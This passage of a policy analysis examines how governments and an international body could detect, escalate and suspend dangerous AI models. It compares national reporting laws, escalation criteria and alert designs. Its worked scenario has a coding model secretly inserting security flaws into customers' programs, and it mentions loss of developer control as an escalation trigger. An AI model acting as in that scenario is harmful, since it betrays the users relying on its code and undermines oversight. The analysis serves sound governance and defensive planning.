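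Chinese law would have little effect on the leading American models, because their developers do not offer them in China. China also could not use it to recall the Chinese models that people elsewhere have already downloaded.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea is home to Samsung and SK Hynix, which make much of the specialised memory in AI processors. Its AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026 and places safety duties on developers whose models exceed a computing threshold. The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

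The act does not create a channel for reporting serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found only one South Korean duty to report such incidents, in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Under these guidelines, a bank should immediately report an AI incident that might grow into a risk to the whole financial system, but the developer of the bank's model has no equivalent duty.

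In Taiwan, where the chip manufacturer TSMC is based, Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report serious AI incidents. Taiwan does control exports of strategic technology, and in June 2025 it added the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC to the list of companies to which such exports need a permit. It could use the same law to delay shipments to a company named in an alert, though this would not affect chips already in use.

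Taiwan is not a member of the UN or WHO, and a UN body for AI would probably exclude it too. If that body followed WHO's model and addressed its recommendations to member states, they would not formally reach the government with the most direct legal power over TSMC.

### The powers compared

| Host state or market | Firms its law can reach | Reporting deadline | Power to order | Can a foreign or international alert trigger it? |
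|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers that sell models in the EU | Models: no fixed period in the Act, 2 to 15 days under the Code. High-risk systems: 2, 10 or 15 days | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Not directly, but the AI Office could open an inquiry |
| United States, federal | Developers, cloud providers and chipmakers | No general deadline for AI incidents | Prioritise supplies, control exports, block foreign dealings; no clear power to shut down a model at home | No; the president or an agency decides |
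| California | Frontier developers | 24 hours if life is at imminent risk, otherwise 15 days | No specific power to halt a model | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | No specific power to halt a model | No |
| China | Developers, cloud providers and chipmakers in China | 1 or 4 hours for relatively serious cyber incidents | Broad emergency powers | No; the government decides |
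| South Korea | Developers that serve Korean users; memory-chip makers | No binding deadline for AI incidents | Stop or correct a violation; control exports | No; the government decides |
| Taiwan | TSMC and other chip firms | None for AI incidents | Control exports | No; the government decides |

No government in the table has to act on an alert from outside, so an AI alert would begin in much the same legal position as a WHO recommendation. Governments could change this and still control the decision by passing a law that requires the relevant minister to respond to an international alert within 48 hours, either by issuing an order or by publishing reasons for declining. The International Health Regulations already require a similar explanation from states, though for measures that go beyond WHO's advice rather than fall short of it.

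Reports would not automatically reach an international body. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments or international organisations. Under the EU's Omnibus, information the AI Office collects when it investigates a developer's products "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". An EU official who learned of a danger to people in other countries might therefore need a separate legal basis, or the company's consent, to send the evidence abroad. Any agreement creating an international body would have to deal with these limits, or the body would depend on what companies chose to publish.

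### How many countries have a complete reporting duty?

Schwab and colleagues looked for such duties in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI. They recorded each relevant provision separately and recorded an absence only after completing a predefined search. Outside experts helped check the results for each jurisdiction.

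The researchers treated a complete reporting duty as having four elements:

- an authority that receives the report
- an event that triggers the duty
- a period within which the company must report
- a consequence for failing to do so

A search of 20 jurisdictions found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident reporting. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two are Articles 73 and 75(1a) of the EU AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI. The EU is therefore the only jurisdiction of the 20 that imposes a reporting duty on companies with both a deadline and a consequence. Ten have no reporting duty of their own, although two of these, France and Germany, are subject to the EU's.

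Article 55, the EU rule for the most capable models, fails the test because it sets no fixed deadline. Schwab and colleagues argue that a company cannot breach a duty without a stated deadline. This seems too strict, since a court could surely find that a six-month wait was an "undue delay". But a vague deadline makes it easier for a company to dispute that it is late, and in an emergency that dispute might not be settled until after the danger has passed.

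The four-part test measures whether a government can enforce a duty, not how many useful reports it receives. India has separated some reporting from punishment in the hope that companies will be more candid. Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 also suggest that a company may report without a legal threat. But voluntary reporting is least reliable for incidents that would seriously damage the company, which are often the ones other countries most need to know about.

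Many countries route AI reports through older systems for cyberattacks, data breaches or financial crime. This saves time because officials already know the firms and have powers over them. But these systems still require reports only for the kinds of events they were designed to cover. If a model gave thousands of people harmful medical advice without leaking data or interrupting a service, there might be no duty to report it.

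The study also found no rule requiring anyone to combine reports from different companies. If three developers each notice that a few users have bypassed the same kind of safeguard, each might reasonably consider its own case minor, while someone who saw all three would suspect a common weakness. On the *Hondius*, the operator saw the pattern first because it knew of all three patients. There may be no AI company that sees all the relevant reports, so an international body could usefully combine them even if it could not order anyone to act.

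The mapping excludes the United States and China, where the leading developers are. It also excludes defence and national security law, so some of the 20 governments may have stronger powers than it shows.

### A proposal for 24-hour notification

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a federal system for the United States that would combine reporting with powers to act. It borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, and would work as follows:

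1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat.
2. Any event that weakens a claim in that document counts as an incident.
3. The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident.
4. The agency coordinates containment if necessary.
5. Afterwards, the agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and the company's records, and can require all relevant developers to improve their safety and security.

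Under this definition, if a developer has claimed that its model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid and then finds a user getting such help, it must report the case even if no power is lost. This is an advantage over SB 53, most of whose categories require actual harm. Staff also do not have to guess whether an event "could plausibly" lead to disaster, which is the test in the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard.

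The definition also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each document before release to ensure it contains broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would help, but it would also give the agency influence over when a model goes on sale, which developers would probably resist more than a duty to report.

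The agency's powers during an emergency are less clear than its powers afterwards. In Ortega's examples, it helps electricity companies restore the grid or works with other agencies on vaccines. The proposal clearly makes the later safety improvements compulsory, but it does not specify whether the agency could order the developer to switch off the model. A law based on it should probably include a short-term power to suspend a model, with quick review by a court, because stopping the harm is often more urgent than investigating its cause.

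The proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed break-ins by models still under development. It also leaves open how the rules would apply to models that anyone can download. Because it is a domestic system, a foreign government would learn of an incident only if the American agency chose to share the report.

### What if the United States declined to act?

Suppose an international body warned that criminals were using an American developer's model to attack hospitals in several countries, and asked for the model to be withdrawn. The US government might disagree with the evidence or not want to weaken a leading American company. If the alert were only a recommendation, the United States could ignore it without breaking any rule.

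The EU could order the developer to withdraw the model from its market. That would protect Europeans from some risks, such as harmful advice from a chatbot, but it would do little to stop attackers outside the EU from using the model to attack a hospital in Lyon.

Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute over whether EU pressure would change the company's behaviour worldwide. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra safety documents only for Europe, so European rules need not affect other customers. Others argue that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would be expensive. The answer may depend on what the EU demands. A developer can block European users fairly easily, so a withdrawal would probably stay regional. If the EU demanded a better safeguard instead, the developer would have less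 reason to keep the weaker one anywhere. In a dispute with the United States, the EU might therefore achieve more by requiring a repair than by ordering a recall.

Other countries could act against equipment on their own territory. If the developer rented servers in Ireland or Japan, the government there might be able to shut them down under emergency laws, but the company could move much of the work to servers in the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands could withhold chips and chipmaking machines, but this would take months to have much effect and would hurt many companies unconnected to the alert.

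The United States might also discourage the company from cooperating. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned American technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or data security to satisfy foreign governments could violate US law. A developer that received an international request for its customers' records might face a similar warning, and its lawyers would probably advise it to wait.

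Governments that could not stop the model could still protect potential victims. They could tell hospitals how the attacks worked, help them repair the weaknesses, and ask local internet and cloud companies to block the attackers' accounts. This would be slower and less complete than withdrawing the model, but it would not require American permission. The governments would still need technical details that the developer was best placed to provide, and without an order from Washington, the company would decide for itself whether to share them.

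## Could an international body address AI firms directly?

No rule prevents an international body from writing to an AI company. WHO asked Brussels Airlines to keep flying in 2014 and worked with the operator of the *Hondius* in 2026, although it had no power over either. Both companies had their own reasons to cooperate. If a company would rather not act, or its government tells it to wait, a direct request needs backing, such as a law, a contract or a loss the company would suffer by ignoring it.

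### What the proposals ask of firms

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident should trigger an international response. They reviewed the EU and Californian rules and the emergency systems of other fields, including WHO's, and chose the criteria from 27 possible factors. Assessors go through the criteria in order and then do one of three things: escalate the incident, which mobilises an international response; issue an alert, which offers other countries information or support; or discard the incident.

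| Criterion | What assessors ask | Result if yes | Who probably has the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | Continue | The developer, from its usage logs |
| 2. Scope | Is this kind of AI system within the rules? | Continue | Governments |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Did a model give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did someone steal a dangerous model's weights? Has the developer lost control? | Escalate at once | The developer |
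| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | Assess them together | One developer for faults in its own model; a central body for faults across companies |
| 5. Harm | Is the harm at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate | Hospitals, police and regulators |
| 6. Spread | Has harm crossed borders, or does containing it require action abroad? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases | Several governments, each with part of the picture |
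| 7. Permanence | Will irreversible harm affect other countries? | Escalate | Often nobody for months or years |
| 8. Near miss | Could a failure that almost caused severe harm happen in other systems? | Alert | The developer, a platform operator or outside researchers |

Model theft shows why the developer's information matters. A developer may discover a theft within days but never learn what the thief did with the model. California's SB 53 treats theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, which the developer would have difficulty finding out. Gomez and colleagues propose escalating thefts without waiting for harm.

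They tried the criteria on ten incidents, escalating five, issuing alerts for two and discarding three. Anthropic itself had detected one of the escalated incidents, a cyber-espionage campaign in which state-linked attackers used its coding tool. Another was a group of influence operations funded by Russia's military intelligence agency. Three of its four incidents left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems, and intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors linked the four. An international body that relied only on developers would have missed the connection.

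Gomez and colleagues are less convincing on military AI. They do not propose excluding any domain, but in the tests they discarded a case of AI-assisted military targeting as out of scope, even though they thought it might be the most severe of the ten.

In this framework, the private firm is mainly a source of information. Gomez and colleagues want developers to pool data on incident trends through groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They also argue for mandatory reporting, because developers see most dangers first and have the least incentive to report them. But the framework ends when the assessors classify the incident, and it does not specify who would then contact the developer or what the developer would have to do.

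*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, considers it unlikely that the United States and China will accept binding AI rules before a crisis. It therefore recommends drafting agreements now, with a fixed scope, parts that governments can select to suit the crisis, and enforcement through existing institutions. Its example is a US-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. The draft was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

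The prepared agreements would be between states. Wilkinson and colleagues ask companies to help voluntarily by opening emergency channels to governments, building shutdown mechanisms into their systems, and agreeing with competitors on who does what. If someone crossed a pre-agreed "red line", the companies would coordinate to shut down or repair models. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that current conditions are "highly unfavourable" for such protocols. They also want governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily, which would take effect automatically under defined conditions. Only a state could therefore compel a firm that refused to cooperate.

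Truby's opinion article in *Time*, *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, called on governments to establish emergency response plans. AllMind's summary, published under the same title, lists agreed definitions and triggers, a global coordinator anchored in the UN, compatible incident reporting and plans to keep essential services running. Companies would presumably supply many of the reports, but the summary does not mention a procedure for instructing them. The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* describes a second article, in which Truby warned that fragmented national or corporate reactions would be dangerous. He proposed shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. A single channel would reduce the risk of contradictory instructions, but somebody would still need the authority to make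 companies follow them.

NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* supports the UN's Global Dialogue, Scientific Panel and technology office as a start, and argues that the world should build the institutions it needs before an AI catastrophe happens. If such an institution admitted companies as well as states, it would have company contacts to call in an emergency, but membership alone would not give it the power to overrule the companies.

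### Emergency action by online platforms

The EU already has a law for instructing private technology companies in a crisis. Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*, covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A crisis means extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The recital quoted by Hannes Snellman gives wars, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as examples. The procedure is as follows:

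1. The European Board for Digital Services, which consists of national regulators, recommends action.
2. The European Commission adopts a decision addressed to one or more companies. It can require them to assess whether their services contribute to the threat, take measures against it and report back.
3. Each company chooses its own measures, which must be effective and proportionate.
4. The Commission publishes the decision and monitors the results. It can require a company to reconsider measures that are not working.
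5. The requirements expire after three months at most, unless the Commission extends them by up to three more.

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36. In October 2023, when footage of Hamas's attack on Israel was spreading online, the Board did not yet exist, so nobody could make the recommendation needed to trigger it. The Commission instead used its ordinary powers to demand information from X. Its technology chief later said the mechanism could be activated in special cases, according to MLex's *Platforms under DSA have to assess risks for electoral processes*.

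The EU's "rapid response" system for elections operates under a code of conduct that platforms have signed, and it lets fact-checkers and civil society groups quickly flag content to them. Brussels Signal's *EC launches DSA crackdown on ‘disinformation’ ahead of Hungary elections* (2026) reported that the system was activated in March and would run until a week after Hungary's vote on 12 April. The system is separate from the Commission's crisis power, so its activation is not evidence that the Commission has used that power. The Commission is also preparing an "incidents and crisis protocol", which *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025) describes as a way for EU and national authorities to coordinate faster.

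Article 36 would apply to an AI model only if a company had built it into one of these very large services. Its drafting is still a useful template for AI, especially the time limit and the company's freedom to choose a measure. A developer might be able to remove a danger by disabling one function, whereas an official who doesn't know the system could easily order a complete shutdown.

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. In the first 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, but the other 300,000 or so got past the filter. Two months after the attack, New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments for governments and technology companies. The large American platforms signed at the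 start, although the US government declined to join until 2021. Companies also have their own emergency protocol for terrorist content, which they have used several times.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, then created a protocol for attacks that the perpetrator films or broadcasts. Once the Forum activates it, members share "hashes", digital fingerprints that identify copies of a file without the file itself being sent. Each company decides whether to remove matching content from its own service. The Forum first activated the protocol in October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. It used it again after shootings in Glendale, Arizona, in 2020 and in Buffalo and Memphis in 2022.

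Twitch cut off the Buffalo gunman's broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, but a copy on a smaller video site received more than three million views. An AI alert would have a similar weakness if it reached the large providers but missed a small one that also ran the model.

It would also require much more of developers. A platform can check a murder video in minutes, and deleting it costs almost nothing, but a developer might need days to verify that its model is dangerous and would lose customers while the model was offline. The protocol is good evidence that competitors can exchange warnings quickly, but much weaker evidence that they would all withdraw a profitable product.

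### Four ways to design an alert

An international body could address its recommendations only to states, as WHO does, and let each government decide whether to approach the firms on its territory. States would accept this option most easily because they would give up no control. But a company might first hear of the danger from the news, and no one would have to tell the body whether the company had acted.

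**National laws that an alert triggers.** States would agree beforehand to pass a law requiring their authorities to order a suspension when they receive a valid alert. Financial sanctions already work roughly like this. When the UN Security Council adds a person to a sanctions list, member states must freeze that person's assets. Some national laws give the listing immediate effect, so banks act on it without waiting for a minister.

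Governments accept this partly because the major powers can block a listing before it takes effect. The United States and China would probably demand the same power to block AI alerts. The law would save time once everyone agreed, but a host state that objected could stop an alert from being issued. A system without a veto would avoid that problem, though the states with the most important firms might not join it.

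**Simultaneous notices to firms and states.** The body would send the same warning to each affected company and its government, naming the model and version and asking the company to reply within a fixed time. The company would have no duty to suspend the model, but it might have to explain a refusal. Companies could reply with technical information that governments lack, such as how many customers use the dangerous function. They could also send reports to the body without waiting for a ministry to forward them, which would help the body find faults that several developers share.

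An international body could sign contracts with AI firms. A firm would promise in advance to suspend a model for a short period when the body issued a defined type of alert, and to report certain incidents. As with WHO's vaccine contracts, the body would need to offer something in return.

An international body could offer AI firms warnings gathered from their competitors, which no developer can collect alone. It could offer a safety assessment that several governments accept, so that a company wouldn't have to repeat the same tests in each country. It could also promise that competitors would have to stop at the same time. These offers would probably appeal more to small developers than to the leading ones, which have their own testers and can already sell almost everywhere. If governments bought AI services only from companies that had signed, even the largest would have a reason to join,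 but the offer would again depend on states.

### One dangerous model in three countries

Suppose an AI model that writes software has begun adding a hidden security flaw to its customers' programs. Two cloud providers, North and South, run the model. North is based in country A and runs 50% of the model's capacity there and 30% in country B. South is based in country C and runs the remaining 20% there.

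An international body decides to ask for a suspension. B and C agree. A's government considers the evidence weak, refuses to order anything and asks North to wait. The developer, also in A, follows its government and leaves the decision to the providers. The hours below are assumed for illustration.

| Step | Assumed hours |
|---|---|
| The body writes and sends the alert | 2 |
| A government office passes it to the right ministry | 12 |
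| The ministry finds a suitable legal power and decides to use it | 48 |
| Or the ministry checks the alert under a law written for the purpose | 4 |
| The ministry serves an order on the provider | 4 |
| A provider decides whether to follow a notice that does not bind it | 12 |
| Or a provider checks that the alert meets the terms of its contract | 4 |
| The provider suspends the model | 6 |

If recommendations go only to states, B and C need 72 hours (2 + 12 + 48 + 4 + 6). A law that the alert triggers shortens the 48-hour step to 4 hours, which cuts the total to 28 hours. A has either not joined that system or refuses to apply it, and nobody can force it to do so within a week.

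If the body notifies the providers directly, South suspends the model after 2 + 12 + 6 = 20 hours. North waits, as A has asked, so B has to order it to stop, which takes the full 72 hours. With a contract instead, North has already promised to suspend the model, and A's request to wait does not legally prevent it from doing so. Both providers therefore stop after 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 hours.

The flaw reaches more programs the longer the model runs and the more servers it runs on, so the last column gives the model's running time in the first week, converted to hours at full capacity. For recommendations to states, this is 0.5 × 168 + 0.5 × 72 = 120 hours. The calculation assumes that North has no spare servers in A for customers from B and C.

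| Design | Stops in C (20%) | Stops in B (30%) | Stops in A (50%) | Full-capacity hours in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | No | No | No | 168 |
| Recommendations to states only | 72 hours | 72 hours | No | 120 |
| National laws that the alert triggers | 28 hours | 28 hours | No | 98 |
| Notices to firms and states | 20 hours | 72 hours | No | 110 |
| Contracts | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 |
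| Contracts, but A legally forbids suspension on its territory | 12 hours | 12 hours | No | 90 |

Whenever A's servers keep running, they account for 84 hours. Faster procedures in B and C can reduce only the other 36, so A's decision matters more than how fast B and C act. The contract does much better because it gives North a reason to act that does not depend on its government. If A turns its request into a legal prohibition, most of that advantage disappears.

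The result for direct notices depends on whether North follows the notice despite A's request. If it did, the model would stop everywhere after 20 hours, nearly as fast as under the contract. The contract also helps only if both providers have signed. If South had not signed, C would have to use its ordinary powers, and the total would rise from 12 hours to 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 72 = 24 hours.

Measuring capacity makes sense here because the harm grows with use. Stopping half the servers would achieve much less if the danger were a small criminal group that needed only one account, since the group could buy access in A.

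### Who gave the body this authority?

An international body that instructs companies would exercise power over people who cannot vote its leaders out. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* treats who declares an international AI emergency as an institutional problem as much as a technical one. The EU faces similar criticism although it has an elected parliament and courts. The Heritage Foundation (2026), an American think tank, argued that the EU's programme against disinformation, which includes the planned crisis protocol, risks "insulating a powerful supranational bureaucracy from dissent and accountability".

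While the EU was negotiating Article 36, Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* (2022) raised a related concern, warning that the late proposal for a crisis mechanism would enable far-reaching restrictions on freedom of expression. The final text gave the Board a role and set a time limit. ISD's *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022) nevertheless called for clear definitions, responsibilities and procedures to protect fundamental rights.

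This objection is strongest when an alert concerns what people can say or read. The criteria of Gomez and colleagues could produce such alerts, since cases of political disinformation met their threshold for escalation. Limiting direct notices to their three immediate triggers (help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a dangerous model and loss of control) would avoid most disputes about speech. The body could still warn governments about influence campaigns and let them decide how to respond under their own constitutions.

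Conflicting orders are harder to avoid. An EU law known as the blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, so a company that does business in both places can face incompatible legal duties. A government that opposed AI alerts could pass a similar law forbidding companies to comply with them. That law would override a company's contract with an international body, because no company can promise to break the law where it operates.

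A cloud provider may be able to obey both governments by stopping the model in B and running it in A. A developer would find it harder to obey both if B demands a worldwide withdrawal. The body should therefore ask for action country by country when host states disagree, even though this leaves part of the danger in place. The contract could also require the company to disclose any order that prevents it from complying, unless that order is secret. Other countries would then at least know they had to protect themselves.

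### Can rivals legally pause together?

Competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to reduce output, and a joint pause by AI developers could look like such an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues write that an industry protocol must "supersede competition", but companies cannot exempt themselves from the law by signing a protocol.

Governments can protect cooperating firms from competition-law risks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to set up a voluntary agreement among suppliers of medical equipment, which gave participants a defence against competition claims. The European Commission told drug makers in a letter that their temporary cooperation to prevent shortages did not raise competition concerns. Similar approval for AI pauses should be in place before an emergency and should limit what companies may discuss. Companies need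 to know which model to suspend and for how long, but not one another's prices or customers.

The risk is lower if each company receives the same notice and decides alone, as the platforms do with terrorist videos. But a company has less reason to stop if it can't be sure its competitors will. An American administration that opposed an alert would also be unlikely to protect American companies that followed it.

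A detailed warning could also teach attackers how to misuse a model. The body could give the technical details only to companies and officials who need them, and publish a short notice stating which model it wants suspended and why. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, the former head of the US cybersecurity agency describes a programme in which technology companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and officials shared sensitive threat information. Such sharing is therefore practical within one country, but it would be much harder between rival governments, since each might use a newly discovered weakness for spying.

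The body would also need to publish its evidence later. Otherwise, customers who lost a service could not judge whether the suspension was justified, and companies would have little reason to trust the next warning.

### Who pays when a service stops?

A hospital whose AI system goes offline may sue the provider. If a government ordered the suspension, the provider has a fairly strong defence, because many contracts excuse a company that cannot perform for that reason. A non-binding notice from an international body might not count. The provider's lawyers could then advise it to keep the model running until a ministry issued an order, and the alert would lose most of its speed.

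Providers could solve this by changing their terms of service to allow suspension after an alert from a named body, and governments could protect companies that acted in good faith. Neither step would help the hospital treat patients that night. SUTD's *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* recommends that important AI systems have substitute models, clear ways to hand work to people, and procedures for a sudden change in access. A body that expects hospitals to lose a model at short notice should ask governments to check these arrangements in advance. It should also allow exceptions where stopping the model is more dangerous than keeping it running.

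### Could the firms take over the body?

The body would depend on companies for data and expertise, and companies could use that dependence to protect their own interests. A leading developer might encourage alerts about a competitor's model, or support alert criteria that would not cover its own products.

The reaction to Anthropic's June 2026 call for a worldwide pause in frontier development shows how such suspicions arise. NUS News' *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (2026) quoted Jungpil Hahn, a professor of information systems, who shared the concern about AI but said that a pause would be difficult to enforce and that Anthropic had a vested interest in one. A warning from a firm with a vested interest may still be true, but someone without that interest should check the evidence before competitors have to act on it.

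Government AI safety institutes could do much of this checking. Wilkinson and colleagues want them to have formal roles in crisis response, and some institutes already have access to companies' unreleased models. Companies could submit evidence and correct technical errors without voting on whether to issue an alert. The Forum for terrorist content is a weaker model for this purpose because technology companies founded and govern it, which matters more when members are deciding whose product to suspend than when they are deleting murder videos.

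### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Suppose *p* is the chance that a suspected danger is real, *H* the harm that a pause would prevent, and *C* the cost of the pause. A pause is worthwhile if

*pH* > *C*.

If a three-day pause costs €20 million and would prevent €400 million in damage, it is worthwhile whenever *p*, the chance that the warning is correct, is above 5%. But a body that acted at 5% would be wrong about 19 times out of 20. That would not be unusual for early warnings. Only six (about 8%) of the 76 Ebola signals that WHO investigated between May and August 2026 were real.

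The calculation leaves out how a false alarm affects responses to later alerts. Companies that had repeatedly lost money on false alarms would take longer to respond, or would stop signing contracts. The body should therefore require stronger evidence than the calculation suggests, except when waiting could make the harm irreversible.

The body could also ask for less than a full suspension while it investigates. The provider of the coding model with the hidden flaw could first stop the model from publishing code automatically and require a person to review its work. Each request should name the affected version and lapse after a few days unless the body renews it with new evidence. The three-month limit in Article 36 is much too long for these requests, because a developer whose model was offline for three months might have few customers left.
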